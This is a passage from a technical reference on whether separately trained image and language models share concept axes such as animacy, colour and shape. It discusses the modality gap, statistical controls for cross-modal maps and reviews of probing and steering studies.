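The training objective allows a gap between image and text embeddings because it depends only on how far matching pairs score above mismatched ones. Suppose one coordinate is g for every image and −g for every text. It adds −g² to the dot product of every image with every text. This lowers every score equally, so the right caption's lead over the others stays the same, and closing the gap would not improve the objective.

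This explains why a gap can persist, but not how it arises. According to the review in *Persistent Representational Misalignment*, Liang and colleagues (2022) attribute the gap to how the models are initialised and optimised. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the different amounts of information in images and captions, an explanation that Gideoni and colleagues share.

The gap can make a classifier that works on one modality fail on the other. Suppose image animals are at (1, 2) and image objects at (−1, 2), while text animals are at (1, −2) and text objects at (−1, −2). The normal (1, 0.6) with a threshold of 1.2 separates the images perfectly, since animals score 2.2 and objects 0.2. But text animals score −0.2 and text objects −2.2, so both fall on the object side. Subtracting each modality's own average first, as for neighbour scores, solves the problem. The gap doesn't affect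 a mean difference computed within one modality, because the subtraction cancels it.

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that images and text share despite the gap. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from four vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each learned direction, they computed the share of its total weight that came from images. Most directions had a share close to 0 or 1, so the autoencoders used them almost only for text or almost only for images.

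However, the directions themselves often encode little about modality. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used each one as a classifier to separate images from text, accuracy was close to chance for many of them, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute the apparent contradiction to the autoencoder's cut-off, which keeps only the strongest directions for each input. Suppose a direction for surfboards scores 0.32 for a typical picture of a surfboard and 0.28 for a typical caption. If the cut-off is 0.30, the autoencoder will use the direction mostly for pictures, even though the scores are almost the same.

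Two directions used for different modalities can still connect them. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined the Bridge Score of directions i and j as

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ z′ⱼ] × (dᵢ · dⱼ).

Here zᵢ is the weight of direction dᵢ in an image, z′ⱼ is the weight of direction dⱼ in its caption, and E is the average over matching image-caption pairs. The score is high if the two directions tend to be active together and point in a similar way. If E[zᵢ z′ⱼ] is 0.04 and the cosine is 0.5, the score is 0.02. If the directions are at right angles, the score is 0 however often they are active together.

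Ignoring the autoencoder's reconstruction error and any constant it adds, an image vector is Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ and its caption's vector is Σⱼ z′ⱼdⱼ. The average dot product between matching images and captions is therefore the sum of all the Bridge Scores, and each score is the contribution of one pair of directions. However, two directions that are active for almost every input can also have a high score without helping to match any particular image to its caption. Subtracting the score for mismatched images and captions would remove this effect.

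Directions for rare concepts also need caution, because they may appear in one training run and not in the next. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained the autoencoder on SigLIP 2 with five random seeds, the average similarity between the resulting sets of 4,096 directions was only 0.16, although it was 0.92 for the 512 directions with the most weight.

The learned directions are unlabelled, so someone has to inspect them to find animacy. A more direct test for a jointly trained model is to compute one animacy direction from images alone and another from captions alone, then take the cosine between them. A high value would show that the model represents animacy along similar directions in both modalities, though training on matched pairs encourages this similarity.

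## Controls needed before saying that concepts map onto each other

In the earlier invented example, an animacy direction was mapped from an image space into a text space, where it sorted 86% of new words correctly. The two models may share an animacy axis, but the result could also arise because the new words were closely related to the old ones, because many directions in this text space happen to separate animals from objects, or because the image model had learned the categories from human labels. Researchers can check each explanation and should start with the data split, because a leak between training and test data inflates every later score.

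### Keeping whole concepts out of the fitting

If a researcher splits the photographs at random, almost every concept appears in both the training and test sets. Like the classifiers described earlier, a map can then score well on the test set by memorising which word belongs to each cluster of photographs. It would score equally well if every concept had been given another concept's word, for example by mapping new photographs of herons to "hammer", and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the two spaces correspond.

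Research on language models and the brain shows how large this effect can be. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so most passages had sentences in both. Scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues therefore built features that recorded which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it, but nothing about language.

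With random splits, these features predicted the scans better than the language model GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. Early and late layers seemed to predict the scans best with random splits, but middle layers did when whole passages were held out.

For pictures and words, the equivalent is to keep all photographs and names of a concept on the same side of the split. Li and colleagues split their data by ImageNet class number, which kept synonyms for one class together. They also removed names that two classes shared, and general names when a more specific one was already on the list.

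As with classifiers, the test is worth repeating with a whole group, such as birds, left out. If accuracy falls from 86% to near chance, the map carries the axis only between close relatives. Researchers should also check the best-scoring test items by hand, since automatic filters can miss near-duplicates, as they did for Koepke and colleagues.

### A map that can fit anything

With 600 pairs and 1,024 image coordinates, a linear map can fit the data perfectly even if the pairs are meaningless. Each text coordinate is predicted using 1,024 adjustable weights, which have to satisfy only 600 equations. Unless the image vectors happen to be linearly dependent, an exact solution exists for any 600 text vectors in any order. A perfect fit to these pairs is therefore not evidence that the spaces correspond.

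Adding pairs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even when the paired vectors are unrelated, ordinary least squares explains on average d/(n − 1) of the variance in the fitting data, where d is the number of image coordinates and n is the number of pairs, with n larger than d + 1. With 4,096 pairs and 1,024 coordinates, that is 25%.

An orthogonal map can't fit arbitrary pairs exactly, because it has to preserve lengths and angles. But in a space with many dimensions, random vectors are all nearly at right angles to each other, so there is little for it to violate. If both spaces have d independent, equally variable coordinates and n is at most d, the average cosine between the mapped vectors and their assigned partners is about

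1 − n/(4d).

For 600 unrelated pairs in 1,024 dimensions, this gives 0.85. On new pairs, the average cosine would be zero.

Only held-out concepts that played no part in choosing the map give a valid test of it. A researcher who tries ten ridge penalties and reports the best test score has fitted the penalty to the test set. Choosing the penalty, the layer and the number of principal components on a further split of the fitting concepts avoids this. Feghhi and colleagues did this with nested cross-validation, which repeats the inner choice for every outer split. A high score on the fitting concepts and a near-chance score on the held-out ones are a clear sign that the map has too much capacity.

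Even with a clean split, it is possible to measure the wrong thing. Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, fitted maps between older image and text vectors in three data sets. They then compared each mapped item's ten nearest neighbours with its neighbours in the original space and in the target space. These are the held-out results for linear maps from ResNet image vectors to text:

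| Data set | Neighbours shared with the image space | Neighbours shared with the text space |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (single words) | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| IAPR TC-12 (short descriptions) | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Wikipedia (article sections) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The mapped image vectors had nearest neighbours more like those in the image model than those in the text model. The mapped vectors also stayed closer to their original model's neighbourhoods when the map was a small neural network or went from text to images. Collell and Moens also passed image vectors through a linear map with random weights. The correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings of semantic similarity barely changed, from 0.534 to 0.533.

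If mapped pictures of animals form a cluster in the text space, this may only show that they already formed one in the image space. The test has to compare mapped pictures with real words. The 0.26 for ImageNet also needs to be compared with the mutual score of the two spaces before any mapping. If that score is already 0.26, the map has not brought the neighbourhoods any closer together.

### Refitting on shuffled pairs

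The next control repeats the procedure after giving each picture in the fitting set a random word. It shows how well a map can do using the general shape of both spaces, without information about which items belong together. Its accuracy at naming individual concepts is usually close to zero, as in the shuffled baseline of Li and colleagues. They ran that baseline between OPT-30B's word vectors and three shuffled copies of them. It used no images, but it scored too far below the real maps for that to matter.

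For a broad axis such as animacy, the margin is much smaller, and 50% can be a misleading baseline. Suppose the text vectors vary along 25 equally important directions, and animals and objects each lie five standard deviations from the midpoint between them. A random direction has a cosine c with the animacy axis, typically about 0.2 in size, and separates animals from objects with accuracy Φ(5c), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. Since 5c is roughly a standard normal variable, the accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and one random direction in seven would reach 86%.

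Maps fitted on shuffled pairs can score even higher than random directions. A direction that a ridge map carries across is a weighted sum of the text vectors in the fitting set, so it tends to follow the direction in which those vectors vary most. If that direction is animacy, many meaningless maps will separate animals from objects, about half of them with the two groups reversed. The average accuracy over all shuffles will still be about 50%, so researchers need to look at the whole distribution. If 30 of 200 shuffled refits match the real map's score, that score is not evidence of a shared axis.

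As in the earlier shuffle tests, all photographs of a concept have to move together, and the layer and penalty have to be chosen again for each refit. The test pairs stay the same. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes more generally that its guarantees assume interchangeable items, so grouped or clustered samples need restricted shuffles that preserve the groups.

### Shuffling within categories

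A full shuffle destroys every link between the two spaces, including the link between broad categories. A result better than the shuffle shows that the spaces share some structure, but that structure could be only animacy.

Take 50 animals and 50 objects. In both models, each item's ten nearest neighbours all come from its own class, but within the class they are a random selection that has nothing to do with the other model. An animal's image neighbours are then 10 of the other 49 animals, and each of them has a 10/49 chance of being among its text neighbours. The expected mutual score is

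10/49 = 0.20.

After a full shuffle, it is

10/99 = 0.10.

Shuffled scores typically differ from 0.10 by about 0.01, so the observed score is about ten standard deviations above what shuffling produces. With 200 shuffles, the p-value would be 1/201, the smallest possible. Calibrating against the full shuffle doesn't help, because it would still leave a score of about 0.10. A researcher could easily report that the two models agree about which concepts are similar, when they agree only on which things are alive.

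A shuffle within each class pairs each animal picture with the word for a random animal and each object picture with the word for a random object. The expected score stays at 0.20, so the observed score falls in the middle of the shuffled scores, with a p-value of around 0.5.

Two models can pass this test even if they share only subgroups within each class. If the animals are 25 mammals and 25 birds, the objects are 25 tools and 25 vehicles, and the models share only these four groups, the score is 10/24 = 0.42. That is well above the score expected from the within-class shuffle, but shuffling within the four groups would also give an expected score of 0.42. Researchers therefore have to shuffle within the finest categories they don't want to count as agreement, and report which categories they used.

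*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) concludes that separately trained image and language models share fine gradations of meaning that track human judgements. Shuffling within categories tests such a claim directly. The agreement that Koepke and colleagues measured within ImageNet classes suggests that real image and language models share more than the invented pair does, though less than models of the same modality do.

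The same shuffle reveals a problem with carrying animacy through a fitted map. This control pairs each animal picture in the fitting set with the word for a random animal, does the same for objects, and refits the map. The new pairs no longer match concepts correctly and only indicate which pictures show animals. If the new map carries the animacy axis as well as the real map does, matching individual concepts added nothing beyond the animacy labels. The result would then follow almost entirely from the fact that each model encodes animacy, which is claim 1.

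Maps found without any pairs avoid this problem. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) grouped the items in each space into 30 clusters, matched clusters across the spaces by comparing the similarities between clusters within each space, and refined the result into an orthogonal map. Across 21 combinations of separately trained image and language models, the maps were coarse. On average, about 15% of captions ranked above a picture's true caption, compared with 0.06% for CLIP.

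They also used the maps to classify pictures by the nearest class name. Average accuracy was 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A map that carries only animacy is a better baseline than chance (10%). Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles, so guessing within the right group would be correct 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 20% of the time. The maps did much better than that, so on average they carried more than the division between animals and vehicles.

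### Testing every axis against every property

A carried colour direction should predict colour. It should also fail to predict animacy, and a researcher who tests only colour will never find out whether it does. The solution is a table with a row for each carried direction and a column for each property, computed on held-out words in which animacy, shape and colour are crossed. Here is an invented result:

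| Carried direction | Animal or object | Round or long | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 88% | 52% | 49% |
| Shape | 55% | 71% | 51% |
| Colour | 79% | 50% | 54% |

The first two rows are as expected. In the third, the colour direction has become an animacy direction. On an ordinary word list, this could be mistaken for success. If 80% of the red things are objects and 80% of the yellow things are animals, a direction that classifies animacy with 79% accuracy also classifies colour correctly 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 67% of the time.

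This can happen even when the colour direction in the image space is nearly pure. Suppose the image model's mean difference for colour is (1, 0.2), where the first coordinate is colour and the second is animacy. Its cosine with colour is 0.98. If the map carries animacy at full strength but only a tenth of colour, because the colours in photographs barely predict word vectors, the mapped direction is (0.1, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.45 with colour and 0.89 with animacy. A least-squares map shrinks whatever it predicts poorly, so a weakly shared axis tends to be replaced by a strongly shared one that was slightly mixed into it.

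A second table, for directions fitted in the text space itself, helps interpret the first. If the text model's own colour direction reaches only 56%, then 54% is close to the best that a direction carried over by the map could do, and the limit comes from the text model rather than the map. If the text model's colour direction also predicts animacy, the map didn't cause the mixing of colour and animacy either.

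If the table's nine cells were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would look significant by chance 37% of the time. The shuffled refits from the previous control can provide a chance distribution for the entire table.

### Cheap predictors

Two models can also agree because both reflect a simple property that has little to do with the concept. If the names of animals and objects differ by one standard deviation in log frequency, frequency alone sorts 69% of them correctly. Word length might help a little more. In images, average colour, brightness and the amount of fine detail can separate animals on grass from tools on a table.

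The length-and-frequency baseline of Li and colleagues rules out those two properties as an explanation for their naming results. It provides little evidence about a broad axis, because length and frequency can be very poor at identifying one word out of 79,059 and still separate animals from objects well. Simple baselines therefore have to be tested on the same task as the model.

A cheap predictor that scores lower than the model may still explain most of the model's score. Feghhi and colleagues measured this overlap by fitting the simple features alone, the language model alone, and both together. In slightly simplified form, the share of the language model's explained variance that the simple features also explain is

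share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model.

If the model explains 20% of the variance, the simple features 15% and both together 22%, then the simple features account for 1 − (0.22 − 0.15)/0.20 = 65% of what the model explains. Each set of features had its own ridge penalty, because a single penalty tends to underestimate the contribution of a set with few features when the other set has thousands.

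This approach offers an explanation for an earlier finding that language models with random weights predict brain activity better than chance. Some researchers had taken that finding as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like. On the passage data, sentence length and position within the passage predicted the scans better on average than any combination that included the untrained model. Adding the untrained model significantly improved predictions in fewer than 2% of the small volumes of brain tissue measured, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

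The untrained model's sentence vectors reflected sentence length because one of the model's functions turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. Feghhi and colleagues added up the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, so the total of these small positive amounts grew with the number of words. A comparison of captions with pictures could show the same effect if crowded scenes have longer captions. Averaging the token vectors instead of adding them up removes this particular cause.

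An untrained encoder is therefore a useful baseline, but researchers still have to work out what it picks up. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) included a randomly initialised image network among their encoders. They connected each encoder to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, by training a single linear layer on captioned pictures, and had GPT-J describe the pictures.

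This kind of test needs another baseline, because the language model can guess details from context. Once it has recognised a beach, it may add that someone is building a sandcastle, whether or not the image vectors encode one. To control for such guesses, Merullo and colleagues included a "blind" model, which isn't given the picture, in their question-answering tests. If the blind model does as well as one given the picture, the answers came from associations the language model had already learned.

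### Language in the image model, and images in the language model

Two models can pass all the controls so far because people taught them the same categories. Merullo and colleagues compared three image encoders with increasing exposure to language. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled pictures. An NF-ResNet50 learned to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. CLIP learned from full captions.

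All three encoders conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, about equally well. The two trained with labels or captions conveyed categories better than BEIT, with which the language model often confused related animals, such as a hippo and an elephant.

Merullo and colleagues did not control how many vectors each encoder passed to the language model, but this probably doesn't explain BEIT's weakness, since BEIT passed 196 per picture and the ResNet only two. They also included a version of BEIT with extra training on image classification, which is a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. Labels may therefore matter more for an animacy axis, which follows category boundaries, than for a colour or size axis.

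Training on very few labels may be enough to give a model a semantic axis. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares image models trained on eight broad classes with models trained on finer ones. Coarse training gave a better match to human similarity judgements in every semantic category of a set of 1,854 object concepts. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits per picture. If one class boundary separates animals from objects, the training has supplied the animacy axis directly.

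A model trained without labels can still learn from how people selected its training pictures. Li and colleagues regard MAE as their strongest evidence, because it learned without labels and its signal could seemingly come only from the visual world. But MAE was trained on ImageNet, whose makers collected pictures for a list of nouns, so it saw many clear views of single, nameable objects.

Image models can also pick up language from writing inside pictures, such as a shop sign or the name on a package. *Reading Between the Layers* includes a control for this, since agreement between pictures and words might reflect text that appears alongside the objects. A simple version of the control blurs all visible text in the test pictures. If the score drops sharply, part of the agreement came from that text.

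For the language model, the first check is whether it or an earlier version of it was trained on images. Text-only training data can still contain captions, image descriptions written for blind readers, and colour codes. The test captions also need checking, because captions written by an image-text model, as in the ImageNet experiments of Koepke and colleagues, may reflect how that model divides up a picture.

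### What "independent" means here

Li and colleagues argue that language models and unsupervised image models learn from independent data, so the world is their only common source of bias, and any similarity must arise because both model it. They do not distinguish between several meanings of "independent".

Neither model affected the other's training, but their data are statistically dependent. Someone who posts a photograph of a dog on a beach often writes about the dog and the beach on the same page, and an image model may learn from the photograph while a language model learns from the text. Koepke and colleagues therefore expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement on categories.

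People choose what to photograph and what to write about partly for the same reasons, so image and text data can be similar even when they share no pages. Pets, food and famous buildings are common in both, while the undersides of tables are rare in both. Two models could agree because of these choices as well as because of how the world is.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues fitted their maps to pictures and captions that didn't correspond, and that in one test came from different data sets. The fitting therefore didn't depend on known pairs, but this doesn't change the data the models had already been trained on.

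A shuffle test can't separate these causes either, because it only tests whether the two sets of vectors are related. In a better experiment, a researcher could train one language model on text with all captions and image descriptions removed and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text, then compare how well each agrees with an image model trained on footage from cameras that nobody aimed. If the agreement persisted, shared pages and photographers' choices would be less plausible explanations.

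How much it matters why a map works depends on the claim. Someone who wants to use the map to label pictures mainly needs it to work on new concepts. But the claim that models converge because they represent the same reality is about why the map works, so showing that it works is not enough to support it.

The table lists the minimum controls for each of the four claims. Any claim that the agreement arose without joint training also requires checking both models' training data.

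| Claim | Minimum controls | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each model encodes the property | Test on new concepts; shuffle labels concept by concept; cross the property with its likely confounds; compare with cheap predictors and an untrained encoder | Snakes land with the ropes, or word frequency does as well as the model |
| 2. Both models group the same items together | Remove near-duplicates; shuffle the pairing, first fully and then within categories; compare with cheap predictors; enlarge the gallery and measure a same-modality ceiling | The score beats the full shuffle but not the shuffle within categories |
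| 3. A map carries the property's axis to new concepts | All controls for claim 1, in both models; split by concept; set the map's capacity on fitting concepts only; refit on shuffled pairs, fully and within categories; test every carried axis against every property; compare with cheap predictors | Many shuffled maps do as well, or the carried colour axis predicts animacy |
| 4. Individual concepts match one to one | Split by concept, with synonyms together; set the map's capacity on fitting concepts only; rank real words around each mapped picture; refit on pairs shuffled within fine categories; compare with cheap predictors | Pictures of herons land near "stork" as often as near "heron" |

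## What studies have found for animacy, shape and colour

The evidence is strongest for animacy, weaker for colour and weakest for shape. For all three, it mainly supports claim 1, that individual models encode the property. No published study seems to have fitted an animacy, shape or colour direction in an image model, transferred it to a separately trained text model and tested it under the controls for claim 3.

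### Animacy in language models

Most studies of animacy in language models look at one model at a time. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reviews this work, from word embeddings to GPT-2 Small. Lucy and Gauthier (2017) found animacy hard to recover from word embeddings. In GPT-2 Small, Li, Cong and Francis (2026) identified attention heads (components that move information between words) through which animacy affects the choice between active and passive sentences.

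The review looked for the parts of a language model that make it expect a living thing or an inanimate one. It tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B on pairs of sentence openings, such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which suits something inanimate. The result for each opening was the model's average score for 400 to 450 nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", minus its average score for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model passed a pair if the result was positive for the first opening and negative for the second. The models passed 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

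The researchers looked for a circuit, a set of connections between components that produces the behaviour, using only the pairs that each model had passed. They ran the model on the second opening, replaced the signals along chosen connections with those from the first, and measured how much of the difference between the two scores this restored. In Qwen, 1.7% of the connections restored 85% of the difference, while the other models needed 7% to 13%. Random sets of connections restored almost nothing, and cutting the 20 most important connections removed most of the effect in every model. These models therefore use something related to animacy, which a classifier could not have shown.

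It is less clear that this something is animacy in general. The researchers also tested the circuits with other sentence openings, with names in place of common nouns, and with both changes at once:

| Change to the task | Accuracy of the circuits | Accuracy of the whole models |
|---|---|---|
| New openings | 33–95% | 84–92% |
| Names instead of nouns | 69–89% | 100% |
| Both | 5–52% | 84–94% |

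The whole models still did well when both things changed, so they must rely partly on connections outside the circuits.

Every animate noun in the original test refers to a person, so the test contrasts human agents with inanimate causes such as storms. It leaves out animals like snakes and starfish. An image model's animacy direction usually separates animals from objects, which may be a different axis.

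The researchers also found that the two kinds of verb form separate groups before the first layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet reflect the words around it. This shows that verbs like "examined" and "blinded" start with different vectors, but not that the model arranges nouns by animacy. A stricter check would test the circuits on verbs that weren't used to find them, and the researchers suggest this kind of split for future work.

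### Animacy in vision models and the brain

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They reduced each model's table of similarities between photographs to 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. They then scored how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models, correcting for the overlap that remains when the photographs are shuffled. The highest score was 0.54, well below the ceiling of 0.84, which is the typical score when the reduction is repeated on a single model.

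Participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and judged what the photographs had in common. Among the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by object or concept, sometimes along with appearance. Only 4% made no sense to the participants, compared with 78% of the least shared dimensions. Some dimensions group animals, while others group food or household objects.

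This is good evidence that vision models converge on categories, but weaker evidence for an animacy axis. A dimension on which animals have high weights could reflect fur and faces instead, and the photographs don't vary animacy independently of shape or texture. The comparison also includes no text-only models.

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, comes closest to carrying an animacy axis between two separate systems, though one of them is the human brain. The data are fMRI scans of five people looking at photographs, and the activations of three vision models for the same photographs. The method has four steps:

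1. Fit an animacy CAV in a third space, such as CLIP's vectors for captions of the photographs.
2. Fit linear maps that predict how a step along this CAV changes the brain's activity and the vision model's activations.
3. Fit another linear map that translates brain activity into the vision model's activations, and one for the reverse direction.
4. Translate the brain's predicted change and compare it with the vision model's predicted change, then do the same in reverse.

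If the two systems share the axis, the translated change should match the direct one. The score is the remaining error divided by the error after shuffling, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than a shuffle. On 50 photographs from categories not used in the fitting, animacy scored 0.39, the best of the six main properties. Texture energy (roughly, how much fine repeated pattern a picture contains) was next at 0.52, and real-world object size scored 0.72.

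The averages overstate animacy's lead over texture energy, because one of the three third spaces couldn't predict texture energy from its own vectors at all. DreamSim, a model tuned to human judgements of similarity, was the only space that could predict all six properties. With DreamSim alone, animacy scored 0.37 and texture energy 0.40.

A score of 1 is also too lenient a baseline. In a simulation, Kamitani included a model that preserved none of the properties the simulated brain encoded, and it still scored about 0.58. One likely reason is that all the maps are fitted on the same data, so the direct and translated predictions can agree by reproducing the same noise. The 0.39 for animacy is better than 0.58, but a simulated baseline doesn't transfer directly to real scans.

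Kamitani also ran a version without the third space, which is closer to the test described in this reference. It fits one CAV in the brain data and another in the vision model, then translates the first and compares the two. For one participant and the vision model AlexNet, the cosines were typically below 0.15. These low cosines may not count against claim 3, because the CAVs may have been translated incorrectly. If they came from ridge regression, as those in the third spaces did, they are classifier normals, and only mean differences can be correctly moved forward through the map. Repeating the comparison with mean differences would show whether the poor match comes from the systems or from the calculation.

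### Relations between colours and the colours of things

The evidence that text models encode how colours relate to each other is stronger than the evidence that they encode the typical colours of objects. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared text models' vectors for colour terms with a colour space based on human perception. They found a significant match, closer for warm colours than for cool ones. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples linking colour words to numerical colour codes. Small models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, also handled some colours that were not among the examples.

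These models are several generations old, but the later result from Huh and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. A model may be able to learn these relations from text about colour codes and paint alone, so it could produce these results without knowing what particular objects look like.

Typical colours may be harder to learn from text. Writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow, and the findings on blind people and sensorimotor features described earlier also suggest caution. A direct test would fit a direction for red on words such as "ladybird" and "brick", then check whether it also picks out "cricket ball" and "lobster" from a crossed set. No study seems to have run this test in a text model and then compared the direction with one carried over from an image model.

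An experiment in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* suggests that colour contributes little to the overall agreement between images and captions. The researchers fitted ridge maps between separately trained vision and language models on 1,000 photographs from COCO, then repeated this with altered photographs. Turning the photographs grey did not significantly reduce agreement in either direction of mapping, while removing the main objects and leaving only the background reduced it sharply.

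The vision models may still represent colour. The score averages over all coordinates of the predicted vectors, so a property that affects only a few of them could disappear with little effect on the score. The models tested were versions of DINOv2, which learns by matching altered copies of the same picture. Such alterations usually include colour changes, which would teach a model to give colour less weight.

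Kamitani's third spaces allow a rough comparison of all three axes. The table shows how well ridge regression used three kinds of vector to predict properties of 1,200 photographs. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Property | CLIP, from captions | DINOv2, from photographs | DreamSim, from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or not | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Red–green balance | 0.21 | −2.28 | 0.61 |
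| Blue–yellow balance | 0.26 | −1.86 | 0.69 |
| Curved or straight edges | 0.03 | −2.26 | 0.41 |

The captions contain almost all the information needed to tell whether a photograph shows an animal, a little about the photograph's colours, and almost nothing about its edges. The colours here are those of each photograph, not the typical colours of objects. CLIP's text encoder was also trained with an image encoder, so the first column can't show what a text-only model would encode.

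The large negative scores for DINOv2 probably come from overfitting. With five-fold cross-validation, each regression fitted 768 weights to 960 photographs. Ordinary least squares would then score about −4 on a property unrelated to the vectors, compared with about −1.2 for the other two models, whose regressions had 512 weights. A stronger ridge penalty would raise such scores to about 0 and might show that DINOv2 does encode colour.

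The animacy scores could be wrong in the other direction. The dataset has only 150 categories, with eight photographs in each, so splitting the photographs at random would cause the leak described in the previous section.

### Colour and shape directions inside vision-language models

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, report the most detailed tests of colour and shape directions. They studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In each model, a vision encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the words of a question.

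They drew pictures of a single object on a white background, using six colours and six shapes in all 36 combinations, at 81 positions each. Colour and shape are therefore uncorrelated in the set. To get the direction for "red square", they averaged the vectors of the red-square images, subtracted the average over all images, and scaled the result to length one. This is the same calculation as in FastCAV.

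For comparison, they trained probes to detect each colour, or each combination of colour and shape, in scenes with many objects. They also made a cleaned-up version of the 36 combination probes by keeping only their ten main directions of variation. Ten directions are enough if the effects of colour and shape add up, because six colours span five dimensions around their average and so do six shapes.

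They tested the directions by steering. To change concept A into concept B, they replaced every image vector h with

h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B.

If a vector has a component of 3 along "red", the formula removes it and adds 3 along "blue". In one example, Qwen then described the red rose in a photograph as blue.

The main colour test used 60 photographs, and the model had to name the new colour. In the test of colour and shape together, the model looked at drawn objects. It had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one, and leave an unrelated third object alone. Each cell gives the success rates for Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, in that order:

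| Method | Colour, photographs | Colour and shape, drawings | Shape, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4%, 61%, 4% | 0%, 2%, 0% | 0.3%, 3%, 0.2% |
| Cleaned-up probe | 32%, 92%, 16% | 44%, 47%, 18% | 9%, 22%, 1% |
| Average | 85%, 88%, 96% | 78%, 36%, 75% | 20%, 1%, 26% |

The averages work well for colour. A random push would rarely make a model name the colour the researchers had chosen, so these rates are strong evidence that the directions encode colour. The directions also transfer from flat drawings to photographs with shadows and many shades.

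The original probes mostly fail, although they detected colours in new scenes with at least 99.6% accuracy. This fits what Pahde and colleagues found earlier, that the best direction for detecting a concept can poorly describe how the concept changes the activations. However, the probes were trained on crowded scenes and the averages came from single objects, so the different pictures may explain part of the difference.

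Shape steering on photographs is much weaker, and its success varies widely with the original shape. With averages as directions, Qwen changed its answer to the chosen shape in 86% of attempts when the original shape was a star and 68% when it was a heart, but in at most 3% when it was a square, triangle or circle. Savietto and colleagues suggest that drawn shapes are too unlike natural ones, since a round pool and a drawn circle have little in common besides being round. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models lack a general shape direction, but it does show that a direction fitted on drawings can't be assumed to work on photographs.

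### What the 36 vectors have in common

Savietto and colleagues also computed the cosine between every pair of the 36 directions. In all three models, objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar directions than objects that shared neither, and it hardly mattered which colour or shape they shared.

A simple sum of a colour part and a shape part would produce this pattern. Suppose the two parts have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the six colours are evenly spaced around their average, as are the six shapes. Two different colours then have a cosine of −1/5. A red square and a red circle have a cosine of

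(1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4,

while a red square and a blue circle have a cosine of (−0.2 − 0.2)/2 = −0.2. In Gemma, pairs with the same colour and pairs with the same shape formed two separate clusters, which would happen if one part were longer than the other.

Some of this structure may already be in the pixels, because a red square and a red circle both contain red patches. An untrained vision encoder would be a useful baseline for measuring how much the trained models add.

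The researchers also computed directions for 100 hues. These formed a closed loop, as on a colour wheel, but hues that people would call green were bunched together. The similarities between hues had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 across the three models. The bunching resembles the way people perceive colours within one named category as more alike. Savietto and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the language model's words or arises within the vision encoder.

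They then asked whether similar directions lead to mistakes. In a search task, the models had to decide whether, for example, a purple heart was present among up to 40 objects. The more similar the closest wrong object was to the target, the more often the models got it wrong. When the target was present, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97. When it was absent, it was between −0.69 and −0.88. (The paper's conclusion gives a minimum strength of 0.83, which overlooks the −0.69 for Gemma.)

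These correlations are between averages over groups of trials, which makes them higher than they would be for single trials. They also can't show whether the similarity of the directions has an effect of its own. Objects have similar directions mainly when they share a colour or shape, and sharing one of these may be enough to make a purple star confusing, whatever the exact cosine.

In a second task, which provides a better comparison, the models had to pick which of several coloured squares was most like a target colour. Cosines between hue directions had correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 with the models' confidence, while distance on the colour wheel reached only 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the model picked. The hue directions therefore provide information about the models' uncertainty that distance on the colour wheel doesn't.

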